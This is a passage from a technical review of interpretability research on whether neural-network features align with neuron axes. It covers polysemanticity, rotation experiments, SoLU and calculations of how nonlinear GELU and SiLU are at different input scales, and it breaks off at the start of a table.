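The discussion so far has assumed that each feature has a direction, whether or not it lies along a neuron axis. That assumption can fail when a layer has too few neurons. Zhou and Klindt's alignment theorem assumes exactly as many neurons as features, but they also proved a result for layers with fewer. If the layer has fewer neurons than there are independent combinations of features that affect the class probabilities, the encoder with the lowest classification loss is nonlinear in the features, except in special cases.

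A linear encoder with m neurons can't distinguish inputs that differ only along certain directions in feature space. When m is below n′, some of those directions change the correct class probabilities, so the network gives the same output for inputs that need different ones. For a fixed readout, a nonlinear encoder can map each input to the best activations for that input. These activations usually don't change in proportion to the features, because the function that turns scores into probabilities is nonlinear.

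The theorem assumes that feature values vary continuously over some region and that the directions a linear encoder ignores pass through this region. Zhou and Klindt tested it with n′ = 8, three feature distributions and layers of two to ten neurons. A nonlinear encoder always had a lower loss than a linear one when the layer had fewer than eight neurons. With eight or more, both matched the true class probabilities almost perfectly.

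This result limits the question of whether features lie along neuron axes to linear codes, because "aligned" and "rotated" describe only those. If the best encoder is nonlinear, a feature direction is only an approximation, and it may be more accurate for some inputs than others. The result doesn't favour or rule out neuron axes.

### Polysemantic neurons that arise by chance

A shortage of neurons can't fully explain polysemantic neurons, because they also appear when there are enough neurons for every feature. The network trained on eight ANDs had 16 neurons, enough for each AND to have its own, and the mixed networks of Jermyn and colleagues had twice as many neurons as features.

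In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues propose that random initial weights can assign two features to the same neuron and that training then strengthens the overlap. They call this incidental polysemanticity and present it as an additional cause, compatible with superposition.

*Incidental polysemanticity* describes a simple model that encodes n features in m ≥ n neurons and reconstructs them as ReLU(WWᵀx), without biases. The model is trained on one feature at a time, with a penalty on absolute activations. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero with equal force, while the pressure to represent a feature strengthens large weights more than small ones. Each feature therefore tends to end up represented by the neuron with the largest weight for it.

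Two features have their largest weight on the same one of the m neurons with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training removes at least one of them from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The output ReLU then separates them, so the loss doesn't push either feature off the neuron. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs shares a neuron with opposite signs with probability 1/(2m), so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m).

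Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons fitted this formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the smallest network and four in the largest. Reducing the expected number to one would take 16,384 neurons, even though superposition stops being necessary at 256 neurons, when there is one for each feature.

But this model provides little evidence about elementwise nonlinearities, because its hidden layer is linear and the penalty on activations is what singles out the neuron axes. Its inputs also never contain two features at once. A reader of the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features co-occurred often enough, and the researchers agreed that the result depends on features not co-occurring. Two features with opposite signs on one neuron partly cancel when both are present, which would favour separating them during training.

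Adler and colleagues hypothesize that the sets of neurons in their AND network overlap because of a different kind of accident. Overlapping sets can be arranged in many more ways than separate ones, so they think gradient descent is more likely to end in a local minimum where the sets overlap.

Further training might distinguish a chance collision from superposition. Measuring angles between feature directions wouldn't work, because two features on opposite sides of one neuron overlap completely. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and continuing to train, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. The loss should stay about the same if the features had collided by chance without raising it, and fall if the layer had been short of neurons.

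## Experiments that move or remove the preferred axes

Researchers choose the features of a toy model, so they can check directly whether each one has its own neuron. Nobody has a complete list of features for a network trained on photographs or text, so several researchers have instead moved or removed the preferred axes. They applied the activation function along other directions, replaced it with one that has no special directions, or rotated a trained layer and measured how much accuracy the network lost.

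### Tanh along rotated axes

If z is a layer's vector of pre-activations and e₁, …, eₙ are the neuron axes, elementwise tanh is

F(z) = tanh(z · e₁) e₁ + … + tanh(z · eₙ) eₙ.

Replacing the neuron axes with other perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, bₙ gives a function of the same shape that acts along rotated axes. Bird trained networks with such functions in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, using directions he found numerically that are only approximately perpendicular. Activations should gather around the new directions if the function causes alignment, but still around the neuron axes if individual neurons are special for some other reason.

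The networks were small autoencoders for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. To remove other possible sources of preferred axes, Bird used gradient descent with momentum, which, unlike Adam, commutes with rotations, and drew the initial weights from a rotation-symmetric distribution. In the main experiment, he measured the pre-activations of the innermost layer, which had no activation function before it. Tanh therefore couldn't have moved the vectors towards its axes by squashing them, so any alignment had to come from what the earlier weights had learned.

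To measure alignment, Bird picks two of the directions b and turns a unit vector s, the "spotlight", through a full circle in the plane they span. At each angle he counts the share of inputs for which

z · s / |z| ≥ 0.9,

meaning that the pre-activation vector points within about 26 degrees of the spotlight. He repeats this for every pair of directions. If the vectors gather around the directions b, the share peaks whenever the spotlight lines up with one of them.

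In a digit autoencoder with 24 neurons, the shares were very low before training and peaked at the directions b afterwards. The peaks reached about 90 percent of the test images in some planes but stayed near zero in many others. For comparison, a 26-degree cone in 24 dimensions covers less than a billionth of all directions.

Bird then measured a trained ten-neuron network in three ways, using planes spanned by the directions b, by the neuron axes and by random directions. Only the directions b gave a clear signal. The neuron axes produced one small bump, which he attributes to a chance overlap or a few stray inputs. The clusters had moved with the activation function to its new axes, which is good evidence that the function caused them.

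However, clusters of activation vectors can differ from feature directions. Suppose two neurons each represent one feature, and both features are always present and vary uniformly between 0 and 1. This code is axis-aligned, but its activation vectors fill a square instead of gathering along the axes. Clusters match features more closely when features occur one at a time. The 90 percent peaks are also hard to interpret as features, because they mean that the activation vectors for nine images in ten pointed close to the same axis. A large constant along that axis could produce such a peak without carrying any information about the image.

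Bird compared image categories in the CIFAR autoencoder to see what its axes might represent. Along one axis, ships and aeroplanes had strongly negative values, while frogs, horses, trucks and deer had positive ones. He suggests that this axis represents woodland as opposed to sky and water, and he found several others that behaved almost identically. But he picked these examples by hand, and some axes showed no such pattern, so he treats the finding as preliminary.

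The function doesn't always attract activations to its axes. When Bird used n + 1 evenly spread directions instead of n perpendicular ones, activations clustered as far from the directions as possible in small networks but along them in larger ones. He doesn't know why the results differ with network size.

### Tanh without axes

In a follow-up, Bird tested what happens without preferred axes by comparing elementwise tanh with isotropic tanh, which commutes with every rotation. Each autoencoder mapped a CIFAR image to 18 numbers, applied one of the two functions and reconstructed the image from the result. He trained five networks with each function for 125 passes through the data, again with momentum gradient descent.

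For this study he replaced the spotlight with a method that also shows how long the vectors are. For each pair of neuron axes, it keeps the pre-activation vectors within about 41 degrees of the plane the two axes span, then overlays the plots of all 153 planes.

Training with elementwise tanh gathered the vectors into the narrow beams along axes and diagonals described earlier, while the plots for isotropic tanh showed smooth, roughly circular clouds. About 2,000 points passed the 41-degree test in a typical isotropic network, compared with about 200,000 in a trained elementwise one. A vector close to one axis appears in all 17 planes that contain that axis, so one image can contribute several points to these totals.

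Part of this result follows from symmetry, because nothing in the isotropic networks or their training favours one orientation of the hidden layer. Their codes could line up with the neuron axes only by chance. The results from the elementwise networks are more informative, because symmetry alone doesn't predict that their vectors will form tight beams or that many of the beams will lie along axes.

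Bird also concludes that isotropic networks tend to keep their representations continuous, whereas elementwise functions split them into discrete clusters. The plots are weaker evidence for this. In 18 dimensions, the 153 planes and their 41-degree margins cover at most about a fifth of all directions, so most tight clusters pointing away from the axes would not appear. Some isotropic networks with more layers formed visible clusters in directions unrelated to the axes. Bird takes this as a sign that isotropic networks can still cluster their representations when the task favours it.

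The plots can also suggest alignment that isn't there. Because the planes meet along the neuron axes, a small random surplus of vectors near one axis shows up many times. Bird applied the method to random data with no preferred directions and found faint alignment in many of the plots. The images cause a second artefact, because pixel values between 0 and 1 give them all a large common component, which the first layer sends in one direction. When he repeated the experiments with standardised pixels to reduce this effect, the difference between the two functions remained, although the elementwise clusters became more diffuse.

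### Leaky ReLU

Tanh flattens out at both ends, which might explain the clusters. Leaky ReLU doesn't flatten out, so Bird ran the same comparison with it. His isotropic counterpart multiplies vectors shorter than 1 by 0.01 and subtracts 0.99 from the length of longer ones. He also tried versions of leaky ReLU that treat positive and negative values alike, with a small slope near zero and a slope of 1 further out.

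| Function | Usual clusters in the first hidden layer |
|---|---|
| Elementwise tanh | along axes, sometimes diagonals |
| Leaky ReLU | along one diagonal, in both directions |
| Leaky ReLU made symmetric | mostly along axes |
| Isotropic tanh or leaky ReLU | none consistently tied to the axes |

Ordinary leaky ReLU is the closest of these functions to ReLU, and its clusters lay mostly off the neuron axes. Making the function symmetric moved the clusters onto the axes. Both versions break the rotation symmetry, so whether clusters align with the axes also depends on the function's shape.

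Leaky ReLU leaves a vector unchanged only if all of its entries are positive, which is true of one in 262,144 random directions when there are 18 neurons. Bird suggests that training may therefore place the vectors along the diagonal through this region, so that they cross its boundary and the network can use the change in slope. Offsets could also explain the diagonal, because a network that added a positive constant to every neuron to avoid the bend would move its vectors towards the diagonal's positive end. That could account for only one of the two opposite beams, and the experiments don't test either explanation.

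### Reconstruction error

Elementwise functions usually gave worse reconstructions than isotropic ones, though we might expect the opposite if aligned representations helped these autoencoders. On standardised CIFAR images, isotropic tanh had lower test error than elementwise tanh at every width and depth that Bird tried, with five runs per setting. The same was true on standardised MNIST images, except in the deepest network with 32 neurons, where elementwise tanh was slightly better. Isotropic leaky ReLU did much better than the ordinary version in all the tests.

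Tanh gave mixed results on unstandardised images. In one CIFAR comparison with 32 neurons and two extra layers, an elementwise network trained on such images had the lowest error of all.

Bird regards the lower error as preliminary evidence that clustering discards useful information. The comparison can't establish that, because the two kinds of tanh differ in more than their symmetry. For a vector with all 18 entries equal to 1, elementwise tanh reduces each entry to 0.76 and the length from 4.24 to 3.23, while isotropic tanh reduces each entry to 0.24 and the length to 1.00. The functions therefore compress typical inputs by very different amounts, and either the compression or the symmetry could explain the difference in error.

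The lower error also does not contradict the argument that rotated codes are at a disadvantage, because that argument compares two codes in a layer with the same elementwise function, while this experiment changes the function.

Both clustering studies are by a single researcher, Bird, who judges the clusters mostly from plots instead of a numerical score. The studies use fully connected autoencoders with at most 32 neurons in the measured layers. Neither tests GELU or SiLU, which behave differently near zero from both tanh and leaky ReLU.

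### Rotating an isotropic network

Bird (2026) tested whether a trained isotropic network can be rotated without harm. He trained classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and isotropic tanh on Caltech256 photographs. He then applied the rotations described earlier, which leave each neuron in the first hidden layer connected to just one in the second.

The outputs on test images changed by less than 0.001 percent, which is consistent with rounding error. This held across seven variants of the network with 20 runs each. In the new coordinates, he could rank the connections by strength and remove the weakest. Removing half of the 100 neurons changed the outputs by about 4 percent without retraining, and removing three quarters changed them by about 63 percent.

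The main experiments check that the rotations preserve the function. They don't measure where features lie or whether isotropic networks can perform about as well as ordinary ones.

### Rotating trained ReLU networks

ReLU networks respond very differently to rotation. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* describes a test on a five-layer convolutional classifier with about 87 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each channel in a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, and the test treats each channel as one neuron.

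The researchers chose a layer and multiplied its weights and biases by a matrix A, so that its pre-activations changed from z to Az. They froze the network up to and including that layer, then trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The drop in validation accuracy from before the change to after this fine-tuning is the rotation penalty. They compared two choices of A:

- a random permutation of the channels combined with random positive rescaling
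- a random orthogonal matrix, which mixes all the channels

In both cases the later layers initially receive scrambled inputs. The next layer's weights can exactly undo a permutation with rescaling, but not a random rotation. Consistent with this, permutations with rescaling reduced accuracy much less than random rotations did over ten trials.

The permutations control for the possibility that a network loses accuracy after a rotation only because 50 passes were too few for its later layers to adapt to scrambled inputs. Permuted channels are also scrambled, and the later layers had the same amount of training to adapt to them.

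Brown and colleagues ran a more severe version of the experiment on the same type of network, trained to 92 percent accuracy. They rotated the first layer's pre-activations at random, froze that layer and retrained all the others. Then they rotated and froze the second layer, retrained the remaining layers, and continued this way through the network. Brown also worked on the earlier study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

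Retraining failed to undo the rotations, and the error grew as the rotations reached deeper layers. Rotating the layers raised the error about as much as replacing them with random, untrained ones, so it removed most of the benefit of having trained them. Rotating and freezing just one layer at a time also raised the error significantly, with larger increases for later layers.

ReLU causes the damage. The original weights and biases determine which combinations of inputs the neurons threshold and at what values, and a random rotation replaces these with arbitrary combinations and thresholds.

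### What a rotation penalty can't tell us

These penalties show that the neuron axes matter to the function the network computes, but not that features lie along those axes. For example, if the task is to output ReLU(f₁ − f₂), a network that computes it with one mixed neuron would incur a penalty if the two features were moved onto separate axes.

A random rotation is also a harsh comparison. It tests whether later layers still work when weights trained for one orientation are turned to an arbitrary other one, rather than whether a network could do equally well with mixed features if all its layers trained together from the start. Rotation could also hurt a layer that used offsets to keep its pre-activations positive, where ReLU is linear, because it rotates the offsets too and can leave some pre-activations negative.

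Comparisons between separately trained networks cast more doubt on the idea that each neuron holds one feature. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts, then matched each neuron in one network to a neuron in the other so that the total correlation was as high as possible. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed the average correlation. In all but the narrowest networks, the average was lower for two trained networks than for two untrained ones.

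If both networks had learned the same features and given each one its own neuron, the pairing should have been almost perfect. The poor match could mean that the networks learned different features, that neurons mix features, or both. Either way, the neuron axes can matter within each network even if they hold different features in different networks.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models* joins the early layers of one trained classifier to the later layers of another. The combined network lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at every layer tested except one when the connection could only permute and rescale channels, and almost none when it could mix channels freely. Individual neurons therefore correspond to some extent between these networks, but mixtures of neurons correspond much better.

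### Interpretable units with and without ReLU

The same study also tests more directly whether recognisable concepts lie along neuron axes. The researchers applied network dissection to image classifiers while rotating a layer step by step from its original axes to a random orientation. This method compares each neuron's activations with a fixed list of visual concepts and counts the neurons that match one.

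In an ordinary ResNet-50, the count fell as the rotation increased, but it did not fall in the retrained version mentioned earlier, which has no ReLU on its residual outputs. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function there, the count rose.

This experiment tests the causal effect of ReLU by retraining models without it, and it measures concepts instead of accuracy. The results support the view that ReLU makes recognisable features more likely to align with neurons. But the two models without an activation function had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, so their counts could not fall as far. The method also finds only concepts on its list, and a neuron that matches one of them may also respond to others.

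### Suppressing spread-out activity

The clearest intervention on language models goes the other way and strengthens the preference for single neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, trained transformers of several sizes with either GELU or a function called SoLU in their MLP layers. SoLU multiplies each pre-activation by its share of a softmax:

SoLU(z)ₖ = zₖ · exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)).

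The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, so a rotation can turn one into the other. SoLU maps the first to about (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and the second to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It keeps 95 percent of the length when a single neuron carries the signal, but only 25 percent when four neurons share it equally. GELU keeps almost all of the length in both cases. SoLU is not elementwise, because the sum in the softmax denominator makes each neuron's output depend on all the others.

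The researchers then looked for neurons whose activations a person could quickly explain. They found explanations for 30 to 40 percent of the MLP neurons in the GELU models and 40 to 60 percent in the SoLU models, depending on model size. They randomised and blinded these tests, which matters because such judgements are easy to influence. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* warns that interpretability methods such as salience maps also convinced many researchers, but worked less well than they had thought.

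Since the models learned from scratch with each function, the experiment shows that the choice of function can change how interpretable a transformer's neurons are. However, the SoLU models also had an extra normalisation layer. SoLU alone made the models perform worse, and adding this layer after it restored their performance. The layer rescales each vector to a standard size, so it can partly reverse SoLU's shrinking of signals that are spread out, with no single neuron dominating.

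Features spread over many neurons may therefore survive in the SoLU models at low activations, where a quick look at a neuron would miss them. *Softmax Linear Units* reports some evidence for this and says there is "no free lunch", because the function may make some features easier to interpret by making others even harder to find. The increase in explainable neurons therefore doesn't measure how many features moved onto neuron axes.

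People could explain a substantial minority of the neurons in the GELU transformers, but GELU's preference for neuron axes, whatever its strength, did not give most neurons an obvious meaning.

### Specialised neurons without an output nonlinearity

Some networks have specialised neurons even where no activation function is applied. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner compared image models with brain scans of one person looking at photographs. They used a layer's activations to predict the scan data, ranked the neurons by how much each contributed, and repeated the prediction with only the top few percent.

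They then rotated the activations at random and repeated the same steps. Rotation hardly affects a prediction that uses every neuron, because the new coordinates contain the same information, but it matters when only a few neurons remain. If the best few original neurons predict the scans better than the best few rotated coordinates, the relevant information is concentrated along neuron axes.

They found such concentration in some vision transformers, in layers with no activation function on their outputs. In a few of these, the original neurons did as well as the layer's principal components, the directions that capture the most variance. These transformers have elementwise functions inside their MLP blocks, but linear maps separate those functions from the measured outputs.

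An elementwise function on the layer's output can't be the cause here. Robinson and Bonner suggest, but did not test, that the cause is an optimiser that keeps separate statistics for each weight, as Adam does. This would also fit the networks with linear outputs that aligned with their axes. Bird trained his autoencoders without such an optimiser, so the activation function remains the best explanation for their clusters. An ordinary transformer has both possible causes, so finding specialised neurons in one doesn't show which is responsible.

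Vision transformers with the same architecture also had more specialised neurons when they were trained to match images with text, or trained on images without labels, than when they were trained to classify labelled images. These training methods can differ in their objectives, data and settings, so the comparison doesn't identify which of these caused the difference. A neuron that helps predict brain activity also doesn't necessarily represent a single feature.

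## How nonlinear GELU and SiLU are at different input scales

GELU and SiLU break rotation symmetry at every input scale, but how much this matters depends on how nonlinear they are over the pre-activations a layer receives. A short calculation gives the degree of nonlinearity for any spread of inputs.

### Curvature is highest at zero

Near zero, GELU(z) is about z/2 + 0.399z² and SiLU(z) is about z/2 + z²/4. The symmetry proof uses these expansions. For GELU, the quadratic term is 8 percent of the linear term at z = 0.1 and 40 percent at z = 0.5.

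Tanh is nearly linear around zero and bends further out, which is how people often picture activation functions in general. *Three Decades of Activations* (Kunc and Kléma, 2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, notes that tanh resembles the identity function near zero, which makes training easier if activations stay small. Tanh has no quadratic term in its Taylor expansion around zero, so its curvature there is zero.

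GELU is the other way round. Its second derivative, which *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) works out along with its maximum and minimum, is

GELU″(z) = (2 − z²) ψ(z),

where ψ is the density of the standard normal distribution. It peaks at 0.80 when z = 0, crosses zero at z = ±1.41, reaches its lowest value of −0.11 at z = ±2 and has almost vanished by z = ±4. SiLU's curvature also peaks at zero, at 0.5, and fades more slowly.

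GELU and SiLU are nearly linear on pre-activations near zero only if the spread of those pre-activations is small, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough span. They are also nearly linear on large positive pre-activations, because both functions approach the line φ(z) = z. *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations* (2025) proves that GELU's distance from this line is at most 2e^(−z²/4) for positive z, and the true distance is much smaller. At z = 4, the distance is about 0.0001 for GELU and 0.07 for SiLU.

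GELU and SiLU are both close to z/2 when z is near zero and close to z when z is large and positive. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that both functions lie between these two lines for positive z. If a neuron's inputs range from near zero to well above it, the slope therefore changes from about 1/2 to about 1 across that range.

### The nonlinear share

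We assume a neuron's pre-activation is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and fit a straight line to its activation by least squares. The nonlinear share, v, is the fraction of the activation's variance that this line leaves unexplained.

Other researchers use the same quantity under different names. Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020), in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*, define a "coefficient of non-linearity" that equals v at s = 1 for an activation function shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, compute the fraction of variance unexplained for a whole layer's output.

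GELU and SiLU are both the sum of z/2 and an even function, one that takes the same value at z and −z:

GELU(z) = z/2 + g(z), with g(z) = z(Φ(z) − ½)
SiLU(z) = z/2 + g(z), with g(z) = (z/2) tanh(z/2).

An even function is uncorrelated with z when z is symmetric around zero. The best line therefore has a slope of exactly ½ at every scale and accounts for a variance of s²/4. Everything else is the variance of g, so

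v = Var(g) / (Var(g) + s²/4).

For small s, g(z) is approximately cz², where c is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 for GELU and ¼ for SiLU. The variance of z² is 2s⁴, which makes Var(g) about 2c²s⁴ and v about 8c²s². This gives

v ≈ 4s²/π for GELU and v ≈ s²/2 for SiLU.

For tanh, the first nonlinear term is cubic, and the same method gives a nonlinear share of about 2s⁴/3. At s = 0.25, this is below 0.3 percent, while GELU's share is above 6 percent.

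ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. When z is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, the variance of |z|/2 is (s²/4)(1 − 2/π). The variance of ReLU's output is also proportional to s², so s cancels when we divide the first by the second, giving v = (π − 2)/(2π − 2), or 26.7 percent, at every scale. Agarwal and colleagues list the same value.

GELU has an exact formula too. Let r = s²/(1 + s²) and

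q = (2/π) [arcsin r + 2r/√(1 + 2s²) − r].

Then v = q/(1 + q). SiLU has no comparably simple formula, so its values need numerical integration. The values in the table are our calculations, not measurements from networks. Those for GELU agree with the series for an activation's variance that Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024) derive in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*.

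| Nonlinear share | s = 0.1 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 1.2% | 6.6% | 17.3% | 27.7% | 29.6% |
| SiLU | 0.5% | 2.9% | 9.1% | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| ReLU | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |

The small-scale approximation is good at s = 0.1, where it gives v as 1.3 percent for GELU, but too inaccurate to use by s = 0.5, where it gives 32 percent. To keep v below 5 percent, s must stay below about 0.21 for GELU or 0.34 for SiLU.

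GELU can be more nonlinear than ReLU, even though it smooths ReLU's corner. Above s ≈ 0.9, it leaves slightly more variance unexplained. The unexplained share peaks at 29.7 percent near s = 1.7, then falls towards ReLU's 26.7 percent because GELU closely approximates ReLU at large input scales.

A small nonlinear share can still matter in a deep network because its effect is repeated across many layers. Agarwal and colleagues trained networks with about 32 layers on CIFAR-10 using a shifted and rescaled ReLU whose corner lies 1.6 standard deviations below the mean input. This function has a nonlinear share of only 1.6 percent, yet it was an effective replacement for batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling activations during training.

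### A different way to measure nonlinearity

In *From Alexnet to Transformers*, Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023) object to measuring nonlinearity with a linear fit. Their affinity score instead compares the distribution of a layer's activations with the distribution produced by the best matching linear map plus a constant. The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical. Across the image models they studied, the score didn't correlate consistently with R², the fraction of variance that a linear fit explains.

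One of their objections is that R² has no lower limit, which is true of the fit they describe because it has no constant term. A least-squares fit with a constant always explains between 0 and 100 percent of the variance in the data it was fitted to, so v doesn't have this problem.

For questions about rotation, v is also the better measure, because the next layer has to recover each value from its own activation, not just the right distribution. For example, a function that returns z when |z| is below 1 and −z otherwise leaves the distribution of zero-mean normal inputs unchanged, so its affinity score would be 1, even though no straight line fits it well.

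Bouniot and colleagues confirm that how nonlinear an activation function is depends on the range of its inputs. They passed normally distributed samples through nine activation functions, using 20 evenly spaced means from −20 to 20 and standard deviations from 0.01 to 2. ReLU was nonlinear over a narrow range of means and GELU over a wider one, while SiLU was strongly nonlinear over large ranges. However, the means closest to zero were about ±1, so no samples were centred at zero, where GELU and SiLU curve most.

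### Pre-activations centred away from zero

A bias can move the centre of the pre-activations from 0 to some other mean μ. If the spread around μ is small, the share depends on the slope and curvature there:

v ≈ s² φ″(μ)² / (2φ′(μ)²).

At μ = 0, this reduces to the two approximations above. At μ = 1.41, a fairly modest offset, GELU's curvature is zero, so the s² term vanishes and the function is locally straightest.

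For wider spreads, the best line's slope is the average slope of φ over the inputs. This follows from Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions that Belrose and Rigg use to fit whole layers. For GELU, the average slope is

Φ(a) + aψ(a)/(1 + s²), where a = μ/√(1 + s²).

To derive it, differentiate GELU's average output with respect to μ. Both Wright and colleagues and *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) give a formula for that average. Subtracting the line's variance from the total gives GELU's nonlinear share at other means:

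| Mean | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 8.7% | 99.7% | 17.3% | 1.2% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| s = 1 | 92% | 75% | 27.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% | 0.07% |

Raising the mean input by 2 cuts the nonlinear share by a factor of about 40 when s = 1 and by more than 300 when s = 0.5. Lowering it by 2 can make the activation almost purely nonlinear.

The asymmetry between positive and negative input means comes from the linear part of GELU's output. Because GELU(z) = z + GELU(−z), a linear fit leaves the same variance unexplained at μ and −μ. At positive means, the variance the fit explains is much larger. At μ = −1, close to GELU's minimum, the average slope is almost zero, so the output varies little, and almost all of that variance is nonlinear.

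### How much a rotation changes

The nonlinear share describes one neuron. To turn it into a measure of broken rotation symmetry, we can write the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first few are

1, u, u² − 1, u³ − 3u, …

where u = z/s. If u has a standard normal distribution, these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another. Let hₖ be the polynomial of degree k, scaled to have variance 1 for k ≥ 1, and write

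φ(z) = c₀ + c₁h₁(u) + c₂h₂(u) + c₃h₃(u) + …

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) sets out this expansion for any input mean and variance. Cutting it off at some degree gives the best polynomial fit of that degree, so c₁² is the variance of the best line and

v = (c₂² + c₃² + …) / (c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …).

The quadratic term accounts for 94 percent of the nonlinear variance for GELU at s = 1 and 88 percent for ReLU. Low-degree fits can also work well in trained networks. Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, and quadratic approximations explained over 95 percent of the variance in its outputs at the end of training. The linear approximation got much worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, so a network can move into a more nonlinear range as it learns.

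Suppose a layer has n neurons with independent pre-activations z of standard deviation s, and we rotate z by R. As in the exact test, we compare the new activations, F(Rz), with the rotated old ones, R F(z). The calculation uses a lemma proved by Agarwal and colleagues. If two standard normal variables have correlation ρ, then hₖ of one and hₖ of the other have correlation ρᵏ, while hⱼ of one and hₖ of the other are uncorrelated when j ≠ k.

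After the rotation, the new pre-activation of neuron i has correlation Rᵢⱼ with the old pre-activation of neuron j. In the k-th term, F(Rz) and R F(z) each have variance cₖ² per neuron. Averaged over neurons, the covariance between them is

cₖ² (1/n) Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ · Rᵢⱼᵏ.

One factor of Rᵢⱼ comes from rotating the old activations and the other k come from the lemma. The squared difference between the two vectors is therefore, per neuron,

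2cₖ² (1 − (1/n) Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼᵏ⁺¹).

For k = 1 the sum is Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ² = n, and the difference is zero for every rotation. The linear term commutes with rotation, as it should. If R is a permutation, its entries are 0 or 1 and every other term vanishes too. (The constant c₀ doesn't matter, because the next layer's bias can absorb any change in it.)

For two neurons rotated by an angle θ, the quadratic term contributes 2c₂²(1 − cos³θ). This is 1.29c₂² at 45 degrees but only 0.02c₂² at 5 degrees, so small rotations do very little damage.

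In a wide layer, a random rotation has entries of about 1/√n. Their higher powers sum to nearly zero, so each term with k ≥ 2 contributes its full 2cₖ². These terms sum to 2v times the activation's variance.

The next layer can do slightly better than R⁻¹ by refitting its weights. The rotated layer shares only its linear part with the original, so the combination of new activations that best matches an old one has a correlation of 1 − v with it. It explains (1 − v)² of the old activation's variance and leaves

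1 − (1 − v)²

unmatched. We calculate these values:

| Unmatched variance | s = 0.1 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 2.5% | 12.8% | 31.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |
| SiLU | 1.0% | 5.6% | 17.4% | 36.3% | 48.3% |
| ReLU | 46.2% | 46.2% | 46.2% | 46.2% | 46.2% |

At an input scale of s = 1, randomly rotating a GELU layer loses almost half of the variance in its activations, slightly more than in a ReLU layer. At s = 0.1, the GELU layer is nearly symmetric under rotation.

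### Normally distributed features have no preferred axes

The unmatched variance measures how much a rotation changes a layer, but it doesn't show which orientation is best for storing features. In the setting of the calculation, no orientation is best.

Suppose n independent, normally distributed features of equal variance go into n neurons, and a linear readout has to recover them. Rotating the features gives n new variables with the same joint distribution, so a rotated code stores the new variables as accurately as the aligned code stores the originals. The readout can rotate the new variables back into the originals without adding error, so the two codes have equal loss at every scale and for every activation function, including ReLU.

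Any preference for neuron axes in a storage task has to come from features that aren't normally distributed. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) makes the similar point, about research on when axis-aligned codes are optimal, that there may be no preferred set of features to align if the data have a symmetry. It leaves open how little symmetry is enough to remove the preference.

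If a neuron carries only one feature, its pre-activation follows that feature's distribution, which may be far from normal. The usual arguments for assuming a normal distribution suit neurons that mix many features. Wright and colleagues cite the argument that a pre-activation adds up many inputs, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution whatever the distribution of the inputs. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* also assumes standard normal inputs, and describes this as roughly right, especially with batch normalisation.

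### Rare features with large values

GELU can be much more nonlinear for a sparse feature than for a normally distributed one with the same overall standard deviation. Suppose a feature is absent 95 percent of the time and otherwise normally distributed around zero. If its neuron's pre-activations have an overall standard deviation of 0.1, their standard deviation when the feature is present is 0.45, which takes them well into the curved part of GELU. The nonlinear share is 22 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for a normally distributed pre-activation with the same overall standard deviation.

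Spreading such a feature over many neurons reduces the problem. If 100 neurons share it equally, each moves only a tenth as far. When features are stored at a small scale with GELU, spreading them across neurons can therefore be better than aligning them with individual neurons.

A formula shows when. Scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let m₃ and m₄ be the averages of its third and fourth powers. Send the features through a rotation R and scale the result by s. For small s, GELU adds an error proportional to the square of each pre-activation. A linear readout can remove the part of that error which is itself linear in the features, and the rest remains. Relative to the features' variance, the remaining error is about

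(2s²/π) [2 + (m₄ − 3 − m₃²) (1/n) Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ⁴].

For SiLU, s²/4 replaces 2s²/π. The last factor, (1/n) Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ⁴, is 1 for the aligned code, ½ for the 45-degree code and close to 0 for a random rotation of a wide layer. The aligned code has the lowest error when m₄ − 3 − m₃² is negative, and mixing is better when it is positive. This quantity is zero for normally distributed features.

| Feature | Error of the aligned code relative to a fully mixed one |
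|---|---|
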